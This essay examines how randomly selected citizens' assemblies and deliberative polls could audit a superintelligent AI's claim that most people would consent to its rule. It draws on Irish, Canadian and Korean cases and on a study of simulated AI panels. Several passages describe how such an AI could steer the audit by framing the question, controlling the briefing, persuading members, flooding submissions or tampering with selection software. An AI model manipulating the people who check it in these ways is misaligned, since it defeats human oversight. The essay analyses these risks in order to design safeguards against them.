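# Citizens' assemblies as auditors of a superintelligence's claims about consent

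## What the claim is, and how a randomly selected panel could check it

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, picked by lottery, who study a public question over several days or weekends and then vote on recommendations. Ireland has used one on abortion, France on climate policy, and two Canadian provinces on electoral reform. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, report that organisers used a single free website, Panelot, to select the members of 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025. A superintelligent AI would be far better than people at almost all intellectual work. If one made claims about the wishes of the people it would govern, a citizens' assembly might be asked to check them.

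Suppose an AI reports that 70% of a country's adults would consent to its rule if they had the relevant facts and time to think. The threshold, set beforehand, is 60%, so by the AI's estimate it has passed. This is a consent estimate, meaning a claim that a stated share of a population would agree to a stated arrangement under stated conditions. The population, arrangement and conditions must all be specified before anyone can check the number. "Adults" may or may not include foreign residents. "Rule" could mean setting interest rates or commanding the army, and "time to think" could mean a weekend or ten years. An ordinary opinion poll would not settle whether the estimate is right, because the estimate concerns people who know more and have thought for longer than the poll's respondents.

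### Consent given and consent predicted

Actual consent is agreement that people have given. Hypothetical consent is agreement that they would give under conditions that have not occurred, and the AI's 70% is entirely hypothetical. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973), a critique of John Rawls's theory of justice, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In one of his examples, poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One of them, about to win, refuses to throw the hand in, and another protests that he would surely have agreed to do so if asked before play. Perhaps he would have, but the protester is in effect saying that throwing the hand in is fair, and the imagined agreement adds nothing to that. In another example, a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No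 court should make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. By the same reasoning, the 70% could be exactly right and still give the AI no authority. The reasons those people would have had for agreeing might still count in its favour, and the AI can state them openly and let people dispute them.

Dworkin allowed an exception when a person cannot be consulted but is already inclined to agree. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding, for example, may rightly ask whether he would accept a transfusion. An AI might appeal to this exception in an emergency, but ordinarily a country's adults can answer for themselves. Dworkin also noticed that the reason somebody would have agreed matters a great deal. A player who would have given in only because he badly wanted a game has conceded nothing about fairness. Similarly, the 70% might include many people who would accept the AI's rule only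 because they thought it was coming anyway.

Others think the objection proves less than it seems to. In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Stark (2000) argues that hypothetical consent can help to justify principles even though it does not bind anyone as a promise does. She also distinguishes it from actual consent about a hypothetical situation, such as promising a friend a lift to the airport if the friend's car has not been repaired by then. A panel member who votes to accept the AI's rule on certain conditions has given something like this second kind of consent, but people outside the panel have not.

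The AI's claim, unlike Rawls's, can be tested, whatever its moral weight. Rawls imagined people who did not know their own talents and tastes, and no such people exist to be consulted. But an assembly can give a few hundred people better information and more time. The test matters even to someone who sides with Dworkin, because if the real figure is 45%, the AI has failed by its own standard.

The nearest existing proposal, on the smaller matter of personal data, is in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Kyi, Gölz and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", randomly selected groups that would decide on behalf of everyone affected whether a company may process their data. They start from European data law, which requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and add from a World Economic Forum report that people must be able to withdraw it. They consider software that predicts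 each person's answer a poor substitute, partly because people cannot see what the predictions reveal about them or what data went into the model. A panel auditing an AI would have a narrower job than their assembly, because it would check whether a prediction of consent is true rather than give consent itself.

### Drawing the panel

Sortition is the choice of members by lottery. Most people who are invited do not come, so organisers use a three-step process, described by Flanigan and Volić. They invite a large random sample of residents, collect those who accept into a pool of volunteers, and draw the panel from the pool by a second lottery, with quotas that make the panel resemble the population.

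The pool of volunteers can differ greatly from the country's population. In Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia describes Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019. Organisers wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Of the volunteers, 63% had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of Britons, and people worried about the climate were also overrepresented.

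Quotas correct this but make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose organisers set the panel's size and a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group, such as women or people over 60. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women. Any set of volunteers of the right size that meets all the quotas is an admissible panel, and the lottery gives each admissible panel some probability. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include that person. Since graduates are overrepresented among the volunteers, each graduate must have a lower chance than each early school-leaver. Older software filled the seats one at a time and gave certain volunteers in the British climate case a chance below 0.03%. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, compute the whole lottery in advance to make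 the smallest chance as large as possible. That raises the minimum to 2.6%, where a lottery without quotas would give everyone 6.4%. Organisers can also convert such a lottery into a draw from a published list of equally likely panels, which the public can watch. This might be worth the trouble when auditing an AI, since the AI could be better at tampering with software than anyone is at detecting it.

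Quotas correct only for the traits they list. A 2024 Austrian assembly on wealth inequality invited 10,000 people and used a fair algorithm of this kind to select 50. The panel matched the population well on demographics. Yet Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) found in *The Good Council* that the people willing to take part were more politically engaged than the public and more in favour of redistribution, which they were to discuss. Talukder and Paulis, in *Reconsidering Diversity*, report a similar gap in political interest in Luxembourg, the UK and Poland, regardless of members' social background. Another Austrian field experiment may be more relevant to a question about being ruled. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) found in *Representative Personalities?* that standard invitations drew participants who were unrepresentative in "locus of control", roughly how far people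 believe they themselves determine what happens to them.

Suppose the true share in the running example is 55%, but people wary of AI throw the invitation away, and 70% of those who reply would come to accept the AI's rule. Even with quotas for age, sex and education, the share on the panel could stay close to 70%. The panel would then confirm an estimate that is 15 points too high and on the wrong side of the bar.

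Quotas and comparison surveys could partly address this problem. Climate Assembly UK set a quota for views on climate change, and an audit panel could set one for views on AI, which an ordinary survey can measure in the wider public. This would balance members' initial views, but not how readily they change them. Disslbacher and colleagues also surveyed volunteers who had missed out on a seat and a separate sample of the population. An auditor would want to compare volunteers with the population to measure the skew, and members with the volunteers who missed out to measure the effect of the meetings.

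### How an assembly and a deliberative poll run

Organisers can run a panel in quite different ways. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in an OECD study, reviewed six citizens' assemblies, which averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings spread over about eleven months. Members first hear from and question experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and can often ask for more witnesses. They also receive submissions from the wider public. Trained facilitators then help them weigh the options and draft recommendations. All members vote on the final text, usually by majority, and a minority report often records the dissent.

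A deliberative poll is shorter, larger and more like an experiment than a citizens' assembly. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988, and the polls in Česnulaitytė's data averaged 226 people and 1.6 days. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. Researchers first survey a random sample on the issue, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. Participants get balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with moderators, and agree on questions to put to competing experts. At the end they answer the same survey again. They don't have to reach agreement, and the poll's result is the change in the group's answers.

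Those changes can be large. In a British poll on political reform in 2010, the share of participants who wanted full disclosure of contacts between lobbyists and MPs or civil servants fell from 89% before the poll to 59% after it, so the measure would have met a 60% threshold before but narrowly missed it afterwards. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

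Fishkin's purpose is to find out what the public would think under good conditions. The announcement of Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, a national poll on democratic reform, puts it as what Americans "would really think" if they could weigh the options that way. The term for this is considered opinion, and it is what the AI claims to know. A panel therefore supplies a second, independent estimate of the quantity behind the 70%. (Whether a panel's view counts as the people's own is a separate dispute.) The estimate has errors of its own, which a line of arithmetic keeps apart:

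panel's result = *p* + *v* + *e* + *a*

Here *p* is the considered opinion of the whole population, *v* is the skew from who volunteers, *e* is the chance error from random selection, and *a* is whatever the AI adds by influencing the panel. Only *e* shrinks when organisers enlarge the panel. Because 70% is ten points above the bar, *v* and *a* need only total ten points to make a bare failure look like a confirmation.

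### Three tasks for the audit, three ways to steer it

"Checking the claim" can mean several things, and they call for different panels.

The most direct task is to measure the share again, and a deliberative poll is well suited to this. The organisers should withhold the 70% figure from participants until the last survey is complete, so that it doesn't bias their answers towards that number.

A panel could instead judge the AI's method by checking what data it used, whether it interviewed anyone, and how its earlier forecasts turned out. Members would need time and the power to call witnesses, which suggests using a citizens' assembly. They would also rely heavily on human experts, who may not be able to follow the AI's reasoning much better than the members can.

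The panel could instead judge whether the AI asked the right question, since it might well reproduce the 70% and still reject the question that produced it. Panelists could ask why the figure is 60%, what happens to the 30% who would refuse even on the AI's own figures, whether people can withdraw their consent later, and whether anybody offered them an AI that advises without ruling. They could also consider Dworkin's objection. A deliberative poll is unsuitable for this because, as Česnulaitytė notes, its design leaves participants no room to influence the process.

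Whichever task the panel has, the AI could control the result in three ways. It could set the agenda, meaning the question put to the panel and the options open to it. If the panel must choose between the AI's rule and an unnamed catastrophe, a high figure for consent means little, and the panel is measuring a different *p* from the one in the arithmetic. The AI could also control the briefing, meaning the documents, testimony and answers that members receive. Finally, it could persuade the members, since it may argue better than anyone else in the room.

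Organisers have long known about the first two, because human sponsors (the bodies that commission panels and have a stake in the result) can use them too. Fishkin (2018) describes an advisory committee with differing views that sets the agenda and writes the briefing. *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, by Chwalisz in the same OECD study, calls for a neutrally worded question, some speakers chosen by the citizens, and an arm's-length team with the final say over the process. These rules assume that someone other than the sponsor understands the subject. That may be false with a superintelligence, which could be the only party able to explain what its rule would involve.

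There is already some evidence that much weaker AI systems can shift people's opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and nobody had told the models to persuade. Even so, 44% of the people who discussed US political issues said the conversation had changed their views. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the shifts with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction, but the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans as the polls had. The polls could serve as a benchmark because they were over before these conversations began, so the conversations could not have affected them.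 An AI that talks to the panel auditing it would be influencing the judgment used to check its claims.

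## Ireland: how well an assembly's vote predicted the referendum

A panel that audits a consent estimate produces its own estimate, which should also be checked. Ireland is the best place to look for such a check because its constitution can change only by referendum, and since 2013 randomly selected groups have voted on several proposals before the whole electorate voted on similar ones.

A referendum is an imperfect measure because it records what people decide after an ordinary campaign rather than their considered opinion. But it counts actual consent, so an assembly that reliably predicted referendum results would deserve some trust when no referendum follows.

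### The assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added an Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out nearly all abortion. Parliament set up a citizens' assembly in 2016 and made the amendment its first topic. The assembly had an independent chair and 99 citizens, whom a polling company recruited to match the population by sex, age, region and social class (Harris, 2018, *Bridging representative and direct democracy?*). The chair was Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge. The assembly spent five weekends on abortion and heard 25 experts in medicine, ethics and law, according to its transcript of the last weekend (Citizens' Assembly, 2017).

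The public sent in what Laffoy called a "colossal volume" of submissions. Catholics for Choice reports in *The Irish Citizens Assembly Addresses the Eighth Amendment* that members reviewed 300 of them. An AI could write most of the submissions to such an assembly, and then even a fair random sample would contain mostly the AI's arguments.

Laffoy chose to begin with facts instead of giving each side equal time, though campaign groups did get equal time on the weekend when they spoke. Opponents of abortion thought the result was one-sided. In The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly*, a round-up of reactions, Cora Sherlock of the Pro Life Campaign complained that members had heard from a doctor at the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, which carries out abortions for Irish women, but not from parents who believe the amendment saved their child's life. Laffoy had already answered that the doctor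 spoke in a personal professional capacity and at the members' request. Both Sherlock and Laffoy may be right, since members who can request speakers may still request an unbalanced set.

The legal scholar Eoin Carolan took part in one session. In *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (2017), he credits the organisers with being open and finding the information members wanted. He also mentions that some members alleged lobbying and undue influence, and that others were evidently following the commentary on Twitter.

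The size of the majority varied from vote to vote on the final weekend. South East Radio's *Citizens Assembly Recommends 8th Amendment Referendum* reported that over 87% voted against keeping the amendment in full. Then 56% chose to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 57% preferred a clause that left abortion to parliament over one that dealt with it in the constitution. On the Sunday, members voted on 13 possible grounds for a legal abortion, and 64% accepted the last, "no restriction as to reasons".

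The 64% figure depends on how the votes are counted. Of the 87 valid votes, 52 were for access without restriction as to reason, 29 were against, and six were from people who preferred not to state an opinion. The organisers left out the six, and 52 out of 81 is 64%. The sociologist Evelyn Mahon counts them as non-supporters in newDemocracy's *Citizens Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017), which lowers the figure to just under 60%. With a 60% threshold, like the one in the running example, the proposal would have passed on the organisers' count and failed on Mahon's. Of the 52 in favour, 25 wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 23 wanted a limit of 22 weeks, and four wanted no limit at all.

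Laffoy, her staff and an expert advisory group had spent perhaps 15 hours drafting the ballot papers. Their draft listed eight grounds, and members had to press for the other five. One of those five was "socio-economic reasons", which 72% then accepted. If members had not pressed for it, the assembly would have left no record of its view on that ground.

### Panel votes beside referendum results

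The table compares the assembly's vote with others. The first three panel votes come from the Convention on the Constitution, which sat from 2012 to 2014. Its members were 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and it gave most topics a single weekend. The Citizens' Assembly listed all its ballots in a note for members in March 2017. The Irish referendum results are from *Summary of Referendums* on ElectionsIreland.org.

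| Proposal | Panel's vote | Referendum | How the questions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 79% for, 19% against | 62.1% Yes (2015) | Hardly at all |
| Lower age limit for presidential candidates | 50% for, 47% against | 26.9% Yes (2015) | The panel named no new age; the government proposed 21 instead of 35 |
| Blasphemy | 61% against keeping the offence as it was | 64.9% Yes (2018) | Most of the panel wanted a replacement; the government offered plain removal |
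| Abortion | 64% for access without restriction as to reason | 66.4% Yes (2018) | Voters decided whether parliament could legislate |
| Wider definition of the family | Recommended by the gender equality assembly | 67.7% No (2024) | The government wrote the wording |
| Care, replacing "woman in the home" | 88% for changing the clause (Convention); also recommended by the gender equality assembly | 73.9% No (2024) | The government weakened the wording |
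| New voting system, British Columbia | Over 90% for | 57.7% Yes (2005), 39% Yes (2009) | Hardly at all |
| New voting system, Ontario | Over 90% for | 37% Yes (2007) | Hardly at all |

The abortion result made the Irish assembly famous. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match between the assembly's 64% and the referendum's 66% "a striking correlation". But the government asked voters whether to replace the Eighth Amendment with a clause letting parliament regulate abortion. It had promised a law broadly like the one the assembly proposed, so many voters presumably had that law in mind. Someone who read only the constitutional question might compare the result with the assembly's first ballot instead, which was 21 points too high. An auditor should therefore say in advance which of a panel's votes is the forecast.

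Luck also played a part. For a simple random sample of 81 people, 64% of whom favour something, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so no one could have counted on a match to within three points. The assembly still deserves credit for a forecast that was not obvious at the time. Carolan thought its recommendations were more liberal than most politicians had expected, and Niamh Uí Bhriain of the anti-abortion Life Institute told The Irish Times that she did not believe the public would vote for repeal. The result also counts somewhat against the complaints about witnesses, because both sides then had a year to put their case to the public, and the public still voted for change by about two to one.

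Same-sex marriage is a cleaner comparison, and the panel's support for it was 17 points higher than the referendum's. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The politicians may have skewed the vote, or the volunteers may have been more liberal than the country. The weekend of discussion may also have persuaded people whom the campaign never reached.

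Similar majorities of the Convention and of referendum voters supported changing the blasphemy offence, but they supported different changes. In the Convention, 53% wanted to replace the offence with a general provision that included incitement to religious hatred, and only 38% wanted to remove it altogether. In the referendum, 64.9% of voters approved removing it without a replacement.

The question about presidential candidates was an afterthought in the Convention, which had met to discuss the voting age and the length of the president's term. Members also voted by 94% to give citizens a say in nominating candidates, and at a later meeting by 78% to let Irish citizens abroad vote for president. Before the referendum, The Journal asked why the government was putting only one of the three changes to voters. The government had picked the one that barely half the Convention supported, and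 specified an age the Convention had never considered.

The Canadian assemblies sat in 2004 (British Columbia) and 2006–07 (Ontario), and both recommended a more proportional voting system by huge majorities. The provinces put the proposals to voters much as the assemblies had written them, with a 60% threshold for adoption. In 2005 British Columbia's proposal won a majority but fell just short of the threshold, and it lost heavily when the province held a second vote. Carolan takes the double defeat as evidence that voters are not persuaded merely because a proposal came from a deliberative body. In both provinces, support in the assembly was more than 30 points higher than in the referendum that followed.

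The Irish comparisons also form a skewed sample, because governments choose which recommendations reach the voters. Of the Convention's 38 recommendations, 18 would have required constitutional change, and only a handful have gone to a referendum. The Convention voted 52% to 47% in favour of lowering the voting age, but this never went to a referendum, and the Convention's first report (2013) cites a poll in which only 30% of the public agreed. If ministers tend to avoid referendums they expect to lose, panels will look like better forecasters than they are. It's also unclear how much the panels added to what anyone could have guessed from the liberal trend in Irish opinion. In 2019, for example, 82% of voters approved easier divorce, which no assembly had proposed.

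Turnout in the abortion referendum was 64%, so the 66.4% of voters who chose Yes were about 42% of those entitled to vote. An AI that claimed 70% of all adults would consent could not cite a similar result as proof.

### Why the 2024 amendments failed

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality made 45 recommendations, on subjects from domestic violence to women in politics. One concerned an article of the constitution under which a woman supports the state "by her life within the home" and mothers should not have to take jobs "to the neglect of their duties in the home". The assembly wanted a new clause that did not single out women and that required the state to do what it reasonably could for care, both at home and in the wider community. A parliamentary committee proposed wording of about the same strength.

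The government's text was weaker. It covered only the care that family members give one another, and said the state would "strive to support" it (Electoral Commission, *Referendums on Family and Care*). Years earlier, the Convention had considered the same article and rated how strong the state's duty should be on a five-point scale. Only 20% chose the weakest option, "endeavour to support", which is close to what voters were eventually offered. The Convention had also voted, by 62%, to include carers outside the home.

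The second amendment would have protected families founded on "other durable relationships" as well as those founded on marriage. The assembly had recommended protecting families outside marriage, but the government chose the phrase "other durable relationships".

Glennon offers several explanations for the defeats. One is that the care clause was diluted. If that was decisive, the result does not show what voters thought of the assembly's own proposal. But the family amendment, where Glennon describes no similar weakening, did only about six points better on the same day. Another explanation is that nobody could tell voters what a Yes vote would lead to. The government had not worked out what extra support carers would get or which relationships would count as durable, whereas in 2018 voters could read an outline of the abortion law. It was also unclear what problem the amendments would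 solve, since the existing constitution did not clearly prevent the government from helping carers. Finally, Glennon thinks there was already a public consensus for change before the abortion and marriage votes, but not before these.

The last explanation is the worrying one for anyone who wants to use panels as forecasters, because it implies that a panel matches the public when the public has already made up its mind, but may not otherwise. Government by a superintelligence would be a new idea to most people, more like the care amendment than same-sex marriage. Glennon grants that perhaps nobody can trace a referendum result to a single cause. A survey asking ordinary voters about the assembly's own wording would have helped to show whether they were rejecting the idea or the government's version of it.

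### Reading the briefing and talking about it

Panel members might also differ from the public because they read a briefing or because they discuss the issue in person. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) tried to separate these effects using a pilot assembly held in Ireland in 2011.

A polling firm first interviewed 1,200 people by phone. One hundred of them received briefing papers and then came to a weekend of discussion. The researchers sent the papers on one topic, how to close the government's budget deficit, to others who had shown interest but could not attend, and later re-interviewed 101 of them. A control group answered the survey twice and received nothing.

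The readers' views hardly changed. Among those who attended, opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40%, and support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85%. The largest change was on selling state assets, where opposition rose from 49% to 91% among those who attended but fell from 53% to 49% among the readers. In the later journal version, *Does talking matter?* (2019), O'Malley and colleagues again conclude that deliberation has an effect separate from that of information.

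The study has some weaknesses. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and those who attended were already more interested in politics. The researchers could only assume that the readers had read the papers. Averages can also hide movements in opposite directions, so O'Malley and colleagues measured how far each person moved in either direction. By that measure, the difference between the groups was statistically significant on only two of eight questions, state assets and student fees.

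The two experts who had come to argue about the deficit happened to agree on those two questions. Unlike the readers, those attending could also question the experts in person. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of discussion and live experts, and that effect may be largest when the experts agree. This would matter a great deal if one AI were supplying all the expertise. A rule requiring the AI's documents to be balanced would not cover its live answers to participants, which may be its most effective way to influence them.

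The experiment also suggests how far a panel's views can move from everyone else's. Before the weekend, attenders and readers held similar views on selling state assets. Afterwards they were 42 points apart, although both groups had received the same briefing.

### Does a panel speak for people who weren't in it?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that gaps like this are a reason not to let panels make political decisions. People who did not deliberate would have to obey those who did, which she calls blind deference. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), her reply to critics, defines the term more carefully as deferring with no reason to expect the decision to match the one you would have made yourself after thinking it over with the relevant information.

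On this definition, ignorance of the subject doesn't make deference blind. A voter who knows nothing about monetary policy can still choose a politician who shares her values and expect decisions she would endorse. Even a statistically representative random sample gives her no such assurance, because its members have different values and, for all she knows, the majority could go either way. The Irish assembly split 52 to 29 on unrestricted access to abortion, and an outsider cannot tell from those numbers which group she would have joined.

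Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, replies that the deference need not be blind if the panel's reasons are public. His example is a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan on replacing the state pension with individual invested funds. Support fell from 69% to 29% after deliberation, plainly because participants had realised that they would bear the investment risk themselves. A government has to follow some version of public opinion, and Fishkin thinks it should be the informed one. He compares this to a jury that votes both before and after the trial, where nobody would convict on the first vote.

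The jury comparison is a good argument for preferring informed opinion when somebody must decide, but it doesn't answer Lafont's complaint, because she distinguishes between having a reason to defer and having a reason to expect agreement. Even if jurors are more likely than an absent citizen to reach the right verdict, she would still call it politically blind to defer to them on a question of values. The pension example answers her better, because a Japanese worker who learns that fear of investment risk changed people's minds can ask whether she fears it too and make a fair guess at how she would have voted. She can do this only if the panel publishes its reasons along with its percentages.

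Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to include every voter. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a Deliberation Day, a paid national holiday on which all voters could discuss the issues in small groups, perhaps online with automated moderators. Fishkin adds that very few people ever use Lafont's own remedy, the right of every citizen to challenge laws in court.

The audit's effect depends on whether the panel confirms or contradicts the AI's estimate. Lafont objects to panels that bind outsiders but welcomes those that give people grounds to object. In a passage reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she suggests that minorities could use a panel's considered opinion to challenge an entrenched majority. If the panel puts the share at 45%, it discredits the AI's claim without binding anyone. Even if the panel confirms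 the claim by arriving at 70%, people outside it still have no obligation to accept the AI's rule.

Lafont does not think that free consent is enough for democratic self-government, even when people can withdraw it. In her view, citizens who authorised a dictator to decide everything would not be living in a democracy just because they could change their minds later. By that standard, a referendum in favour of the AI would not make its rule democratic, although it would settle whether people had consented.

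### When panel and public disagree

Suppose 70% of the panel votes in favour, as the AI predicted, but only 45% of voters do so in a referendum. Neither result shows that the other is wrong. The government may have changed the question, as it did in 2024, or the panel may have been too small or its volunteers too keen on AI. The members may also have learned something that would have changed most voters' minds, in which case the AI's estimate could be accurate even though the public refused.

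Surveys that put the panel's exact question to members and to the public, before and after the meetings, could narrow down the cause. If members were already at 70% when they arrived and the public was at 45%, the likely cause is recruitment. If both groups began at 45% and only the members moved, the cause is something that happened at the meetings. It could be learning or steering, and the organisers couldn't tell which from the numbers alone. They would have to examine the briefing, the witnesses and the reasons members gave for changing their minds.

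The opposite could also happen, with 45% support on the panel and 70% in the referendum. The AI would then have actual consent, but from people who might well withdraw it if they studied the question as closely as the panel did. This would be a strong argument for a delay, and for publicizing the panel's reasons before a second vote.

Agreement between the assembly and the referendum also needs scrutiny, because the two results were not fully independent. Irish voters could hear about the assembly's recommendations for a year before they voted on abortion. Carolan doubted that most people followed the details, so the influence may have been slight. An assembly's vote and a referendum could be much less independent if one AI briefed the panel and also answered the public's questions during the campaign. Both votes might then reach 70% because the AI had misled the panel and the public in the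 same way.

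## South Korea's nuclear poll: checking an AI's prediction against a real panel

In 2017, a panel of 471 South Korean citizens decided whether the country should finish two nuclear reactors. Nine years later, researchers had six AI models play the panel's members and compared the simulated results with the real ones. The panel met before the models were built, so the models could not have misled its members.

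### How the poll ran

Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 after promising to scrap the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors and phase out nuclear power over about 40 years. According to *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017), the builders had completed roughly 30% of the work and spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) by October. Moon stopped construction and, after a public outcry, handed the decision to a deliberative poll whose result he promised to follow. All the participants knew he wanted the reactors scrapped.

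A committee of nine ran the poll. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), the committee first interviewed about 20,000 people by phone, and 5,981 of them were willing to take part. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, reports that the committee drew 500 of these by lottery, with quotas for sex, age and opinion on the reactors.

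The opinion quota was flawed because the committee grouped people who were reserving judgement with people who said they did not know, and the don't-knows were less willing to take part. As a result, people who had been reserving judgement made up 28.0% of the final panel, compared with 20.4% originally, according to *신고리 원전 공론조사 데이터 분석을 통한 기술 시민권 탐색* (김, 김 and colleagues, 2018), a study of the panel's survey records. This probably lowered support for construction on the panel slightly, because those reserving judgement later split evenly, while the few don't-knows favoured construction by two to one.

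The learning period lasted 33 days. Members received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side had written a chapter, and half the copies had those two chapters in reverse order. They could also watch eleven video lectures and ask experts from both sides questions. In October, 471 of them met for three days in Cheonan. In each of four sessions, they heard both sides speak, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and returned with one question per group for each side. Many complained that an hour was too short for groups that size, especially since they spent much of it agreeing on their questions.

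Each camp thought the process favoured the other. Environmental campaigners said the playing field was tilted because support for nuclear power was already dominant before the poll began. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which backed construction, had disputed 19 claims in the opponents' chapter. It complained that the opponents had changed two, added notes to five, and left the other 12 as fact. The committee had asked experts to check the numbers in the sourcebook but not the other arguments. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the process was fair. Letting each side write half the briefing keeps either from controlling it, but members still have to judge disputed claims for themselves.

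In the final survey, 59.5% voted to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it for good. The committee had announced beforehand that it would recommend the majority's choice if the gap exceeded the sampling error. The chair's statement, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (김, 2017), gives the error as 3.6 points and the gap as 19. If the 3.6 points apply to each side's share, as such margins usually do, the error on the gap is 7.2 points, because every vote one side loses goes to the other. The 19-point gap is well above that, but a 5-point gap would have passed the committee's test without being statistically significant. An auditor who copies the rule should therefore use the error on the gap.

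World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that Moon accepted the result and asked those who had supported his election pledge to accept it too. The panel he commissioned had overruled him on a campaign promise. It was closer to his position on the wider question of nuclear power's future, which the committee added after the nuclear industry attacked the whole phase-out. On that question, 53.2% wanted the country to reduce nuclear power, 35.5% to maintain it and 9.7% to expand it. Anyone who had asked only about the two reactors might have concluded that the panel supported nuclear power in general.

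### Who changed their minds

The committee asked members about the reactors in the first phone interview, on arrival in Cheonan, and at the end. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that support for construction, excluding undecided members, was 57.0%, 59.3% and 59.2%, respectively.

김 and colleagues found that 197 of the 471 members, or 41.8%, finished with a different answer from the one they started with, which those totals don't show. Most of them, 154 people, went from having no opinion to choosing a side, 81 for construction and 73 against. Only 33 switched sides, 23 towards construction and ten away from it. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that much of this change happened in Cheonan, where the number of undecided members fell from about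 130 to about 13.

Support for construction rose most among members under 30, from 25.0% in the first interview to 38.2% on arrival in Cheonan and 55.9% at the end. Of the 23 members who switched to supporting construction, 14 were under 40, and half of those 14 gave the stability of the electricity supply as their reason. The rise before Cheonan suggests that the study materials had some effect on their own, whereas in the Irish pilot the people who only read a briefing hardly changed their views. The Koreans also had lectures and experts to question, which may explain the difference.

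Members learned something about nuclear power. Their average score on eight factual questions rose from 2.8 to 6.0, though some of the gain may come from practice, because they answered the same questions each time.

### Six simulated panels

A simulated panel consists of AI agents that receive citizens' profiles and answer or deliberate in their place. If such panels worked, an AI could support its consent estimate with millions of simulated deliberations. Jang and colleagues tested the idea on Shin-Kori. They took 498 records from the committee's first survey, matched to the real panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. For each record, they instructed a language model to answer as a South Korean of that age, sex, province, occupation and party allegiance. They left out the person's opinion on the reactors, which the agent had to predict. They did this with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic,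 DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Each agent answered the survey, then answered it again after receiving a short summary of each side's case. The agents then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. In each round, every agent received the discussion so far and contributed one statement. After each round, every agent answered the survey privately.

Jang and colleagues also ran two variations. In the monologue condition, each agent received only its own earlier statements. In the restated condition, the agents debated as before, but each agent's first-round instructions included the side its real counterpart had taken in 2017, unless that person had been undecided.

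The table gives the percentage for resuming construction, leaving out the undecided.

| Panel | At the start | After the information | After debate | After monologue | After debate, position restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
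| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

After debate, all six simulated panels had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result, with errors of 10 to 29 points. At the start, only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was close enough to the real figure for chance to explain the difference. The information then moved five of the six panels away from construction, while the real panel moved slightly towards it.

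A much simpler forecast, that the balance would stay at the first survey's 57.0%, would have beaten every one of them, missing the final figure by 2.2 points.

Restating the real person's position in each agent's instructions brought the results closer, and five of the six panels then had the correct majority. But this was mostly because agents adopted whichever side the instructions gave them. Of the agents whose answers after the summaries had conflicted with that side, 88% to 100% switched to it. The improvement therefore came from human answers the researchers had put in the instructions, and counting those answers would have been more accurate than the debate.

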